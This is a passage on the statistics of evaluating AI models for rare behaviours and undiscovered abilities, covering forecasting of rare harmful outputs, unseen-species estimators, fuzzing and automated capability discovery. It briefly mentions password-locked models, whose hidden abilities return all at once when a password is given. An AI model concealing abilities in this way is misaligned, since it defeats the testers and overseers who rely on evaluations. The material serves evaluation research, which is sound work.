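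In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to measure a very low failure rate by testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure in a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even then, one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

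Reliability growth models predict a program's future failure rate from how quickly it improves as programmers fix its faults. For one experimental program, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target failure rate. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain late in testing rarely cause failures.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period without failures should lead someone to expect. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, in a particular mathematical sense, the probability that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

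t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system therefore has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion. Someone who tests it for only 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably last a million must essentially have believed that before the test.

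That belief needs evidence of its own, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual sources of such evidence weak. If a development method has produced ten adequate systems out of ten, an observer with no prior knowledge should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being adequate. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it is inadequate, which is far more than one in a billion. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the drafters of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also accept that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with statistical testing.

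Much of the difficulty with aircraft comes from how long each test takes. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day, and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure would fall from over a million years to 1.3 years. Short questions to a language model are similarly quick, and a developer can run many copies of the model at once, so three billion trials might be possible, although the developer would also need a way to mark all the answers.

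Repeated testing is expensive for long tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK cost $100,000. At that price per attempt, ruling out a 1 in 100 chance that a model could find a comparable attack on some other scheme would cost about $30 million, and ruling out a 1 in 10,000 chance would cost about $3 billion.

### Forecasting behaviour that testers have not seen

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts before users send it billions. Simulating real use helps, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that it becomes imprecise when a behaviour is rare enough. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behaviour at the larger scale from the smaller test.

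The method uses more than whether each attempt succeeded. Because a model's answers vary, each prompt has some probability of producing the behaviour, even if it did not do so in the test. The researchers call this the elicitation probability. They estimate it for each test prompt and extrapolate from the ten highest values.

In an invented example, a tester estimates how likely each of 1,000 prompts is to produce a certain behaviour. One prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹, or 10 percent. The tester can then forecast that some prompt in a large deployment will produce the behaviour about one time in ten, even if no test has ever produced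 it.

Jones and colleagues justify the extrapolation with extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is roughly linear in ψ when ψ is high. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score that only one prompt in n should exceed.

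The test of this forecasting method used requests for instructions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100 to 1,000 prompts used to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. That is accurate enough for a warning, but a developer could not rely on it to show that an ability is absent.

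Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 percent, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues tried it only on deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that it can fail badly on real prompts. They used prompts marked as toxic in a dataset of user conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such errors may occur when a kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in a large deployment.

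Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. Any resulting claim applies to the retrained model.

Another approach makes the rare behaviour more common during the test and then corrects for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create a less safe version, samples answers from that version, and weights each answer to reflect how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt, but the tester needs access to the model's internals.

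These methods work better for answers that a model usually withholds than for abilities it may not have. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, so they had to know the sentence in advance. Nobody can write that sentence in advance for an undiscovered attack on a cipher.

### What counts as an independent trial

The rule of three treats each trial as a fresh draw, but test prompts often come in families. If a tester writes 1,200 templates and rephrases each one 25 times, the result is 30,000 prompts, but a model that fails on one version will probably fail on many of the others. Kaur uses a standard approximation for this, in which the tester divides the number of prompts by

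1 + (c − 1)ρ

where c is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With c = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 30,000 prompts provide about as much information as 8,800 independent ones.

Repeating one prompt 30,000 times does not help either, because it measures the success rate on that prompt alone. Similarly, an expert who sends 100 messages in one conversation has run only one trial, because each message depends on the model's last reply. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert or a different random seed.

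Anthropic's document about Claude 2 shows how counting prompts rather than responses can cause confusion. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one response worse than a standard refusal. Readers can use this to estimate the share of prompts that cause trouble, but not the share of responses that are bad, because the document does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640 sampled.

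The trials must also come from the conditions of use, including the ways users will try to elicit the ability. Because tests can miss abilities, *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats the most severe danger that any test detects as a lower bound on how dangerous a system is.

Kaur compared two public test suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much the suites differ from real attacks, which matter more for dangerous abilities.

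Repeated failure in a test limits a model's success rate in later use only if something is known about how the prompts in the test compare with those in use. Otherwise, the model could succeed only on a kind of prompt that makes up a millionth of the test and nearly all of later use. If the tester knows that no prompt is more than ten times as likely in use as in the test, the success rate in use can be at most ten times the rate in the test. A test that rules out a success rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher on its own prompts then also rules out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher in use.

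### Several kinds of use at once

Different kinds of users may ask a general-purpose model very different questions. Wu and colleagues study how many tests are needed to estimate a model's error rate in each of m environments, where each environment is a distribution of questions and correct answers. The probability that every estimate is within ε of the true rate must be at least 1 − δ.

If the environments are unrelated, the tester needs at least on the order of m/ε² tests. The proof uses m environments with one question each. For each question, a separate coin toss sets the model's error rate at either 2ε above or 2ε below one half, so tests on one question give no information about the others. Telling the two rates apart takes on the order of 1/ε² tests, because chance variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests. The tester has to do this for all m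 questions. With ε = 0.05 and 100 environments, 1/ε² is 400 and the total is on the order of 40,000 tests.

Asking only for the model's worst error rate across environments doesn't help, because the tester generally has to examine every environment to find out which is worst.

Overlap between environments can considerably reduce the number of test questions needed. If 100 groups of users each draw their questions evenly from a different half of the same pool, one question drawn from the whole pool is relevant to about 50 groups. The tester can use the same set of answers to estimate every group's error rate. For each group, the tester gives its questions a weight of 2 and all others a weight of 0, then averages the weighted errors over the whole set.

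Wu and colleagues measure overlap with the χ²-radius (chi-squared radius), V. Let q be the distribution from which the tester draws questions and pᵢ the distribution in environment i. The distance between them is

χ²(pᵢ‖q) = Σ q(z) (pᵢ(z)/q(z) − 1)²

where the sum runs over all questions z. The tester chooses q to make the largest of these distances as small as possible, and V is that smallest value. In the example, pᵢ(z)/q(z) is either 2 or 0, so every squared term is 1 and V is at most 1. For 100 groups with no questions in common, V is 99.

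The number of tests that is enough for all m environments is on the order of

(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²

The factor 1 + V is at most 2 for the overlapping groups and 100 for the separate ones. The logarithm plays the same role as in the Bonferroni correction. Wu and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable, because some families of m environments with V at most 1 require on the order of (log m)/ε² tests.

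The theorem assumes that the model stays fixed, that the tester knows every environment's distribution well enough to calculate the weights, and that the tester has some chance of drawing every question that can occur in any environment. The matching lower bound, which shows that the dependence on V is necessary, also assumes that very rare questions are not far more likely in any environment than in the tester's sampling. Wu and colleagues do not know whether this condition can be dropped.

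The 1/ε² in these results comes from error rates near one half, where chance variation is greatest. Rare successes vary less, so a tester who sees none needs only about 3/ε trials to rule out a success rate of ε in one environment. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 across 100 unrelated environments, the tester needs 76,000 trials in each, the same as for 100 abilities.

Each of these calculations starts with an ability someone has named and a judge that recognises success at it. Testing 100 abilities 76,000 times each produces 7.6 million responses. If the judge checks each response only for the ability under test, it will miss any other ability the response reveals.

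## Estimating the abilities that no test has yet revealed

To find abilities that nobody has named, a tester can sort every response by the kind of ability it shows and count how often each kind appears. The number of kinds that appear only once or twice gives some indication of how many are still missing.

Statisticians call this the unseen-species problem. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) recounts its origin. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught many specimens of some species but only one each of 118 others. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years of trapping would bring.

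### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing faced a similar problem during the Second World War. As The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, the German navy chose three-letter sequences from a book as part of the key for its Enigma cipher machines. Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a sequence the codebreakers had already seen. His assistant I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953. The missing mass is the remaining probability, that the next sample belongs to a type not yet seen.

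Suppose a tester draws 1,000 tasks independently from a log of real requests, has a model attempt them, and assigns each success to one kind of ability. Failed tasks count towards the 1,000 but add no abilities to the inventory. The tester finds 60 kinds of ability, 12 of which appear exactly once.

Now pick any one of the 1,000 tasks and imagine that it came last. Independent draws from one source could have come in any order, so this is as good a "last task" as any other. It would have revealed something new only if no other task showed the same kind of ability, and that is true of 12 of the 1,000 tasks. The tester can therefore estimate that the next task has about a 1.2 percent chance of revealing a new kind. In general, if f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n samples, the Good–Turing estimate is

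missing mass ≈ f₁/n

The algebra gives the same answer. If kind i has probability pᵢ, it is absent from n draws with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n, so the expected missing mass is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n over all kinds. Kind i appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), so the expected value of the estimate f₁/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). The two sums differ only in the exponent, so on average the estimate is exactly right for a sample one task smaller and very slightly too high for the actual one. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used the counts of kinds seen twice, three times and so on to build better estimators, with a mean squared error about 80 percent of that of f₁/n.

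The estimate often works well. In a simulation of the Enigma problem, The Fuzzing Book's program drew 2,000 messages and found 802 sequences that appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated 40.1 percent chance that the next message will use a new sequence. Of 1,000 further messages, 41.2 percent used one.

The worst-case guarantee is much weaker. The statistician Herbert Robbins proved that the mean squared error is below 1/n, and *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) notes that, for large n, no such general bound can be lower than 0.6/n. With 1,000 tasks, a bound of 1/n allows a typical error of about 3.2 percentage points, more than the 1.2 percent being estimated. The formula also gives zero when no kind appears exactly once, although something new could still turn up.

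A tester who wants a firmer claim can fix the list of 60 kinds and draw a fresh sample. The tester can then treat "anything not on the list" as a single ability and set a confidence limit on it, using the same method as for one named ability. If at most two of 628 fresh tasks reveal an unlisted kind, the tester can be 95 percent confident that unlisted kinds account for less than 1 percent of requests. This bounds how incomplete the inventory is, provided that someone can recognise an unlisted kind when it appears.

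The claim weights each ability by how often it appears in the log. An ability needed for one request in ten million adds almost nothing to the missing mass, even if regulators worry about it most. The result also depends on how the tester sorts abilities into kinds, since a finer scheme usually produces more kinds that appear only once.

### How many kinds remain

The chance that the next task reveals a new kind of ability, called the missing mass, does not determine how many kinds remain to be found. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes how much we will discover in a given period from how much we could ever discover. A missing mass of 1.2 percent could consist of 12 kinds of ability that each appear in one task in 1,000, or 12,000 that each appear in one task in a million.

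Without further assumptions, no sample of tasks can set an upper limit on the number of abilities not yet seen. Suppose the model has a million additional abilities that together appear in one request in 100,000. The chance that any of them shows up in 1,000 tasks is about 1 percent, so about 99 times in 100 the tester would get the same results as if those abilities did not exist. The same is true of a billion additional abilities, as long as together they are just as rare.

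Good accepted this limitation and thought that one could usually estimate only a lower bound on the number of species. *Estimating the number of classes* (2007), which quotes him, shows that confidence intervals for the total are necessarily one-sided and that their upper limits are often infinite. It therefore develops a sequence of lower bounds.

The most widely used lower bound comes from the statistician Anne Chao. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, trace it to studies in which researchers repeatedly captured animals from one population. Let f₀ be the number of kinds not seen and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Their expected values, and that of f₁, are

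- E[f₀] = Σ (1 − pᵢ)^n
- E[f₁] = Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)
- E[f₂] = Σ ½n(n − 1)pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)^(n−2)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large a sum of products can be, given the sums of the squares. As *deriving the chao1 estimator for species richness* sets out line by line, applying it to these sums gives

E[f₀] ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × E[f₁]² / (2E[f₂])

If 8 of the 60 kinds appeared exactly twice, the estimate is about 12² / (2 × 8) = 9, since (n − 1)/n is almost 1. The model probably has at least nine more kinds of ability that this source of tasks could reveal, or at least 69 in total.

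The two sides of the inequality are equal only when every kind is equally likely. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) reports that Chao's formula can severely underestimate the true number when some kinds are much rarer than others. In one of The Fuzzing Book's experiments, a program had shown 61 kinds of behaviour halfway through testing, and the formula gave an estimated total of 65.5. By the end, the program had shown 67.

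Setting an upper limit on the number of kinds requires a minimum probability for each kind. Orlitsky and colleagues note that statistical models for estimating the total all assume that the statistician knows this minimum. If the missing mass is 1.2 percent, at most 120 unseen kinds can each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more, because 120 × 0.0001 = 0.012. The tester can make that claim without knowing anything about rarer kinds.

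### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Fisher's answer to Corbet concerned a limited period, which makes the question easier. Good and George Toulmin later improved on it. If the new sample is t times as large as the old one, they estimate the number of new species as

tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − t⁴f₄ + …

The formula comes from a power series for the chance that a species is absent from the first sample and present in the second. For two more years in Malaya, t is 1, and Corbet's table gives 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + ..., or 75 new species.

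For a longer trip, the highest powers of t dominate the estimate. With t = 2, the same table gives 8,388 new species, but leaving out its last column, which records six species that Corbet trapped 15 times each, changes the estimate to minus 188,220. The result therefore depends mostly on the counts of common butterflies, which provide almost no information about undiscovered ones.

Orlitsky and colleagues reduce the weight of these later terms. They prove that the resulting forecasts are reliable up to a value of t proportional to the logarithm of n, and that no method can forecast reliably further than this for every possible population. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 7 and that of a million is about 14, so a tester who increases the sample from a thousand to a million can forecast only about twice as far ahead, relative to the size of the sample.

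Accuracy also falls well before that limit. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) shows that the best achievable squared error, with the number of new types expressed as a fraction of its maximum, shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(t+1)). For 1,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is 0.001 when t is 1, about 0.03 when t is 3, and about 0.25 when t is 9. Always guessing half the maximum, without using the data, also keeps the squared error at or below 0.25.

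Longer forecasts need an assumption about how common the rare types are. Eriksson studies the case in which their frequencies follow a power law. The forecast then depends only on the number of kinds seen and on α, the share of them seen exactly once. In the example, α is 12/60 = 0.2, so if the power law holds, another 100,000 tasks should reveal about 60 × (101^0.2 − 1) = 91 new kinds. Forecasts can be more accurate in practice than the worst case suggests. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (2014) found that some methods remained accurate when a genetic sample grew more than twentyfold.

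### Fuzzing as the discovery of species

Fuzzing suits these methods because it generates millions of test inputs that software can sort. *STADS* ("software testing as species discovery"; Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a captured animal. An input's species might be the path it takes through the program and whether the program crashes.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 24 hours, AFL had generated 124.8 million inputs without a crash. Of the paths seen, 95 had appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate was 95 / 124,800,000, or about 8 in 10 million.

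This figure is also an upper limit on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input triggers a bug when no input has done so yet. If no input has crashed the program, the next one can crash it only by revealing a new species, so a crash is no more likely than a new species. Similarly, if none of the 60 kinds of ability in the inventory is dangerous, the estimated chance that the next task reveals a dangerous one is at most 1.2 percent.

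The rule of three is a simpler way to put an upper limit on the chance of a crash. If the inputs are independent and the software detects every crash, the limit is 3 / 124,800,000, or about 2 in 100 million, with 95 percent confidence. This is some 30 times lower than the Good–Turing figure, but Good–Turing covers every new kind of behaviour, including kinds for which nobody has written a check. For a list of abilities, that coverage matters more than a tighter limit on one known danger.

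A risk of 8 in 10 million per input does not mean that the program is probably free of bugs. At the speed AFL was running, it should find a new path about every 15 minutes. The estimate also covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If the fuzzer never produces files above a certain size, its results don't show how the program handles larger ones.

Böhme also used Chao's formula to estimate how many paths AFL could eventually find. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, an estimated 77.6 percent of a total of about 6,370. After a week, it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The later estimate suggests that the first was too high, even though Chao's formula is supposed to give a lower bound. That bound holds for expected counts from a fixed source, but actual counts vary by chance, and AFL changes how it generates inputs as it runs.

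### When discoveries come in groups

The simplest version of the Good–Turing argument assumes that each sample shows one type. But a single input can run thousands of pieces of code, and a long task can require several abilities. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show how this inflates the estimate. In their example, a program's first run covers 23 pieces of code. Each has appeared once in one run, so the formula gives 23/1, which cannot be a probability.

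Later, the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of the program and covers more than 1,000 new pieces of code. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, even though only one run has done anything unusual. The formula here measures the expected number of new pieces of code per run. That number is at least as large as the chance of finding anything new, which is at least as large as the chance of finding a bug.

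Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen in no other run. After 100 runs there are three of these, so the estimate is 3 percent. They adapted this from a statistical method for classical Chinese poems, in which several rare characters often appear in the same line. In the inventory of abilities, suppose that a task can now show several kinds at once, and that the 12 kinds seen once all came from five long tasks. The estimated chance that the next task reveals a new kind would then be 0.5 percent instead of 1.2 percent.

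The researchers tested both estimates on eight real programs. For the database program SQLite, the ordinary estimate was off by an average of 8.5 times the true value, and the new one by an average of 14 percent of it. A tester waiting for the ordinary estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would waste about seven times as much testing time as one using the new estimate. Both methods greatly overestimated the chance of finding a bug. In four programs with known bugs, the average error of the new estimate was between about 40 and 350 times the true risk, because most new code contains no bug. Such overestimates waste testing time, but they don't make a program look safer than it is.

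Discoveries cannot be forecast when they can only be made all together. Eriksson imagines that all the animals in a region live in one cave, so that an expedition finds either every species or none. No amount of trapping outside the cave would show how many species are inside. Eriksson avoids the problem by assuming a limit on how many types a single sample can reveal. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models are similar to the cave example, since one password restores many abilities at once.

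### When testers follow their leads

Many fuzzers keep any input that reveals something new and generate further inputs by changing it slightly. This finds bugs faster, but it keeps changing the source of samples, which the Good–Turing argument assumes is fixed. In Böhme's test on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had run 70.5 percent of the program's statements after ten minutes. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent, because AFL had found a productive kind of input and generated variations of it.

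Under these conditions the ordinary estimate tends to be too low, which is the dangerous direction, because n still includes thousands of early inputs that had little chance of reaching the newly opened part of the program. One correction uses only the types seen once since the fuzzer's latest discovery. In Lee and Böhme's experiments, it underestimated the chance of finding something new by a factor of at least 100 in all eight programs. Another correction makes a separate estimate for each input the fuzzer has kept and combines them. Together with the new way of counting, it overestimated the chance by a factor of about 30 on average.

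People who test AI models for dangerous abilities follow up promising answers, as they should to find as much as possible. Their results can add entries to an inventory, but the prompts are not a random sample, so dividing the number of abilities found only once by the number of prompts would not give a valid estimate of what is missing. Testers need a separate random sample to make that estimate.

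### Counting theorems that models have not yet named

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the unseen-species approach to language models. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times.
2. Discard wrong or invented answers by checking them against outside sources.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras".
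4. Count how many items appeared once, twice and so on.
5. Estimate how many new items further questions would bring out, using a version of Good and Toulmin's formula that reduces the weight of the later terms.

For mathematics, the researchers asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 theorems. They accepted a name if it contained the word "theorem" and had a page in one of three reference sources. For medicine, they asked 3,000 times for 50 human diseases and checked the names against a database of 11,872. The unseen items in the table are those the method predicts would appear if the researchers asked 100 times as many further questions.

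| Model | Theorems seen | Theorems unseen (estimate) | Diseases seen | Diseases unseen (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 487 | 589 | 507 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 868 | 196 | 523 | 183 |
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 | 274 | 1,777 | 5,787 |
| LLaMA-V3-3B | 1,035 | 296 | 1,374 | 1,628 |
| Mistral-7B | 753 | 441 | 859 | 417 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 718 | 763 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 81 | 213 | 473 |
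| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 93 | 193 | 559 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 415 | 298 | 8 |

Including estimates of the unseen items changes some rankings. ChatGPT-3.5-turbo named more theorems than the newer ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o has the higher estimated total, 1,189 compared with 1,064.

Li and colleagues also counted the medical subject headings that models covered when finding documents for 340 biomedical questions and when answering them. In the answering task, ChatGPT-4o covered 2,351 of an estimated 19,965 headings that it could cover. Two other tasks measured variety by asking models 1,000 times for a use of language models or for a dream job. Most models gave about 23 percent of the estimated number of distinct answers.

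These totals probably do not measure what a model knows. If they did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would know about 201 theorems and LLaMA-V3-3B, a much smaller model, would know 1,331. More likely, Claude kept giving the same famous theorems when asked the same question. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and more random sampling both raised the totals. The estimate therefore covers what one prompt would bring out under one set of conditions. Questions about particular theorems might reveal many more.

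The forecasts also reach far beyond the range in which the researchers checked them. They hid part of the theorem data and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the rest, while the table uses a factor of 100. How far a forecast can reliably reach depends on the logarithm of the number of requested theorems, which is only about 13 for 600,000 theorems.

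Li and colleagues chose 100 because the estimates stopped growing at a factor of about 80. But their formula levels off whatever the model knows. It uses only items seen up to k times, with k set to 6, 8 or 10. When k is 6, the estimate approaches

6f₁ − 15f₂ + 20f₃ − 15f₄ + 6f₅ − f₆

as the factor grows, and this is a fixed number for any given set of answers. The plateau is therefore no evidence that the model is running out of theorems.

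Naming a theorem is also a very modest ability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it, and that it would be hard for software to recognise which proof techniques a model had used. For diseases, the database allows a more direct test, since someone could ask a model about each of the 11,872 entries.

### One model inventing tasks for another

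KnowSum starts with a question that somebody has already chosen. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had a model choose the tasks. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which can be a copy of the same model. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. The scientist receives a random selection of earlier tasks from an archive, which starts with a few trivial ones.
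2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes a program containing examples, instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty after seeing how the subject does.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The system records consistent success as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness.

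With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, which software sorted into 25 clusters such as puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. Each task cost about 10 cents to create. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple changes to a sentence in order.

Human judges considered 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. They also marked GPT-4o's answers, and the automatic judge's marks agreed with theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. This score combines the share of the automatic judge's passes that people confirmed with the share of people's passes that the automatic judge also passed. The automatic judge was slightly too generous, and agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, where an inventory most needs reliable marking.

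### Whether the subject or the inventor has run out

After 5,000 rounds, about 20 percent of the scientist's proposals still counted as new. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that they had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's abilities. A rate of zero would not have proved that they had, because the scientist could have run out of ideas, or its filter could have become harder to pass as the archive filled up.

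The experiments offer some evidence on which of these matters most. When Lu and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the scientist but replaced the subject with Llama3-8B, a much weaker model, they got 1,395 new tasks in broadly similar categories, 5 percent more than with GPT-4o in both roles. When they kept GPT-4o as the subject but made Claude Sonnet 3.5 the scientist, they got 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters, more than twice the original number of tasks.

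Part of the difference may come from the filter, since Claude may apply a looser standard for what is interestingly new. The totals also include tasks that the subject failed, so the 2,873 tasks can't be counted as 2,873 abilities. Even so, Claude proposed kinds of task that GPT-4o had not, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. If GPT-4o had run out of new tasks to propose, that would have been stronger evidence of its limits as an inventor of tasks than of its limits as a subject.

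The Good–Turing formula cannot estimate the undiscovered abilities here, because the scientist sees earlier tasks and tries not to repeat them, and the filter discards most repeats. Nearly every task in the archive therefore appears once by design, and dividing 1,330 by 5,000 would measure how often proposals pass the filter.

A better check is to have a second model invent tasks independently and see how much the two models' findings overlap. Suppose the first model finds 40 of the subject's abilities, the second finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second model has found half of the abilities that the first found. If it would also find half of all the others, the subject has about 100 abilities that the two models could find, and their lists together contain 70 of them.

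This calculation assumes that an ability found by one inventor is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so they will probably generate many of the same tasks and miss many of the same ones. The overlap will then be too large and the estimated total too low. If both inventors miss an ability for the same reason, their lists could match perfectly without including it.

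## Completeness guarantees for the abilities of planning agents

Two people who invent test tasks can overlook the same ability because neither has a list of possible abilities. A tester can make such a list for a planning agent, which chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, because a fixed vocabulary allows only finitely many abilities. Several research groups have proved that, under certain assumptions, their methods will find all or nearly all of these abilities.

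Most of the methods learn an action model, which describes each action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold before the agent can perform it) and its effects (the facts it makes true). A short action model can determine a very long inventory, because planning software can use it to work out which goals the agent can reach from which starting points.

### Learning from successful runs

In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) considered agents that must not fail even once, such as tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body. Nobody can experiment with such an agent to learn its action model, so the only evidence is records of successful runs, which show the whole situation before and after every action.

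In their example, a truck and a package can each be in any of three places, A, B and C, and the package can also be on the truck. This makes 12 situations, as with the delivery robot. In the first run, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads it.

The first step of this run limits what the action "move from A to B" can require and do. Before the move, the truck was at A and the package at B. Afterwards, both were at B.

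- A fact can be a precondition only if it held before every recorded use of the action. The candidates are "truck at A" and "package at B".
- A fact must be an effect if the action ever made it true. This applies to "truck at B".
- A fact can be an effect only if it held after every recorded use. The candidates are "truck at B" and "package at B".

If s is the set of facts before an action a, and s′ is the set of facts after it, then

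∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

The unions and intersections are taken over every recorded use of the action, and s′ \ s contains the facts that were true after the action but not before. The lower limit on the preconditions is the empty set however many runs there are, because a success never shows that a fact was necessary.

Stern and Juba build a cautious model from the longest list of preconditions and the shortest list of effects consistent with the records. After the first run, this model lets the truck move from A to B only when the package is at B. A second run in which the truck makes the same trip with the package elsewhere removes the unnecessary precondition.

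Every plan that works in the cautious model also works in reality. The model includes all the real preconditions, so it never allows an action that the agent cannot perform. It may leave out a real effect, but only one that would change nothing in the states where the model allows the action. For example, suppose that moving from A to B has the effect "package at B", but no recorded run shows this as a change. The package must then have been at B before every recorded move, so the cautious model lists "package at B" as a precondition.

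An inventory based on the cautious model is therefore sound, but it may be incomplete. Suppose the package is at C and the goal is to get the truck from A to B. After the first run alone, the model yields no plan, although the truck could drive there. With no runs, the model has no actions and the inventory is empty.

### How many runs are enough

No finite number of runs guarantees the exact action model, as Stern and Juba point out. An action may never appear, or it may appear in too few kinds of situation to reveal which facts it needs. They therefore prove a PAC guarantee. They assume that each problem, made up of a starting situation and a goal, comes from a fixed but unknown distribution, together with a run that solves it. The following number of runs is enough:

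m ≥ (2 ln d)(|A|/ε)(|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

- m is the number of runs.
- |A| is the number of actions.
- |X| is the number of variables that describe a situation.
- d is the largest number of values that any variable can take.
- ε is the tolerated chance that the cautious model offers no plan for a new solvable problem.
- δ is the risk that an unlucky set of runs produces a model that exceeds ε.

For an agent with 20 actions and 30 two-valued variables, with ε and δ both at 0.05, this gives

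m ≥ 1.386 × 400 × (30 + 9.64) ≈ 21,983

Thirty two-valued variables can describe more than a billion situations, so about 22,000 runs may cover only a small fraction of them. Those runs are enough because each action has the same preconditions and effects in every situation. The turnstile in the W-method lacked this regularity, so the tester had to check every input in every state.

The proof divides the tolerated error between two ways in which the model can fall short.

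1. The model may lack an action. Call an action rare if it appears in less than ε/(2|A|) of runs, which is 1 in 800 in the example. Even if the model lacks every rare action, this affects at most |A| × ε/(2|A|) = ε/2 of problems. Each of the other actions is missing from all m runs with probability at most (1 − ε/(2|A|))^m. The bound makes m large enough to keep the sum of these probabilities below δ/2.
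2. The model may have too many preconditions. Take any set of preconditions strict enough to block at least ε/2 of runs. The learner can end up with this set only if none of the m runs contradicts it, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε/2)^m. Stern and Juba count d^(|X||A|) possible sets, or 2^600 in the example. Again, m is large enough to keep the sum over all of them below δ/2.

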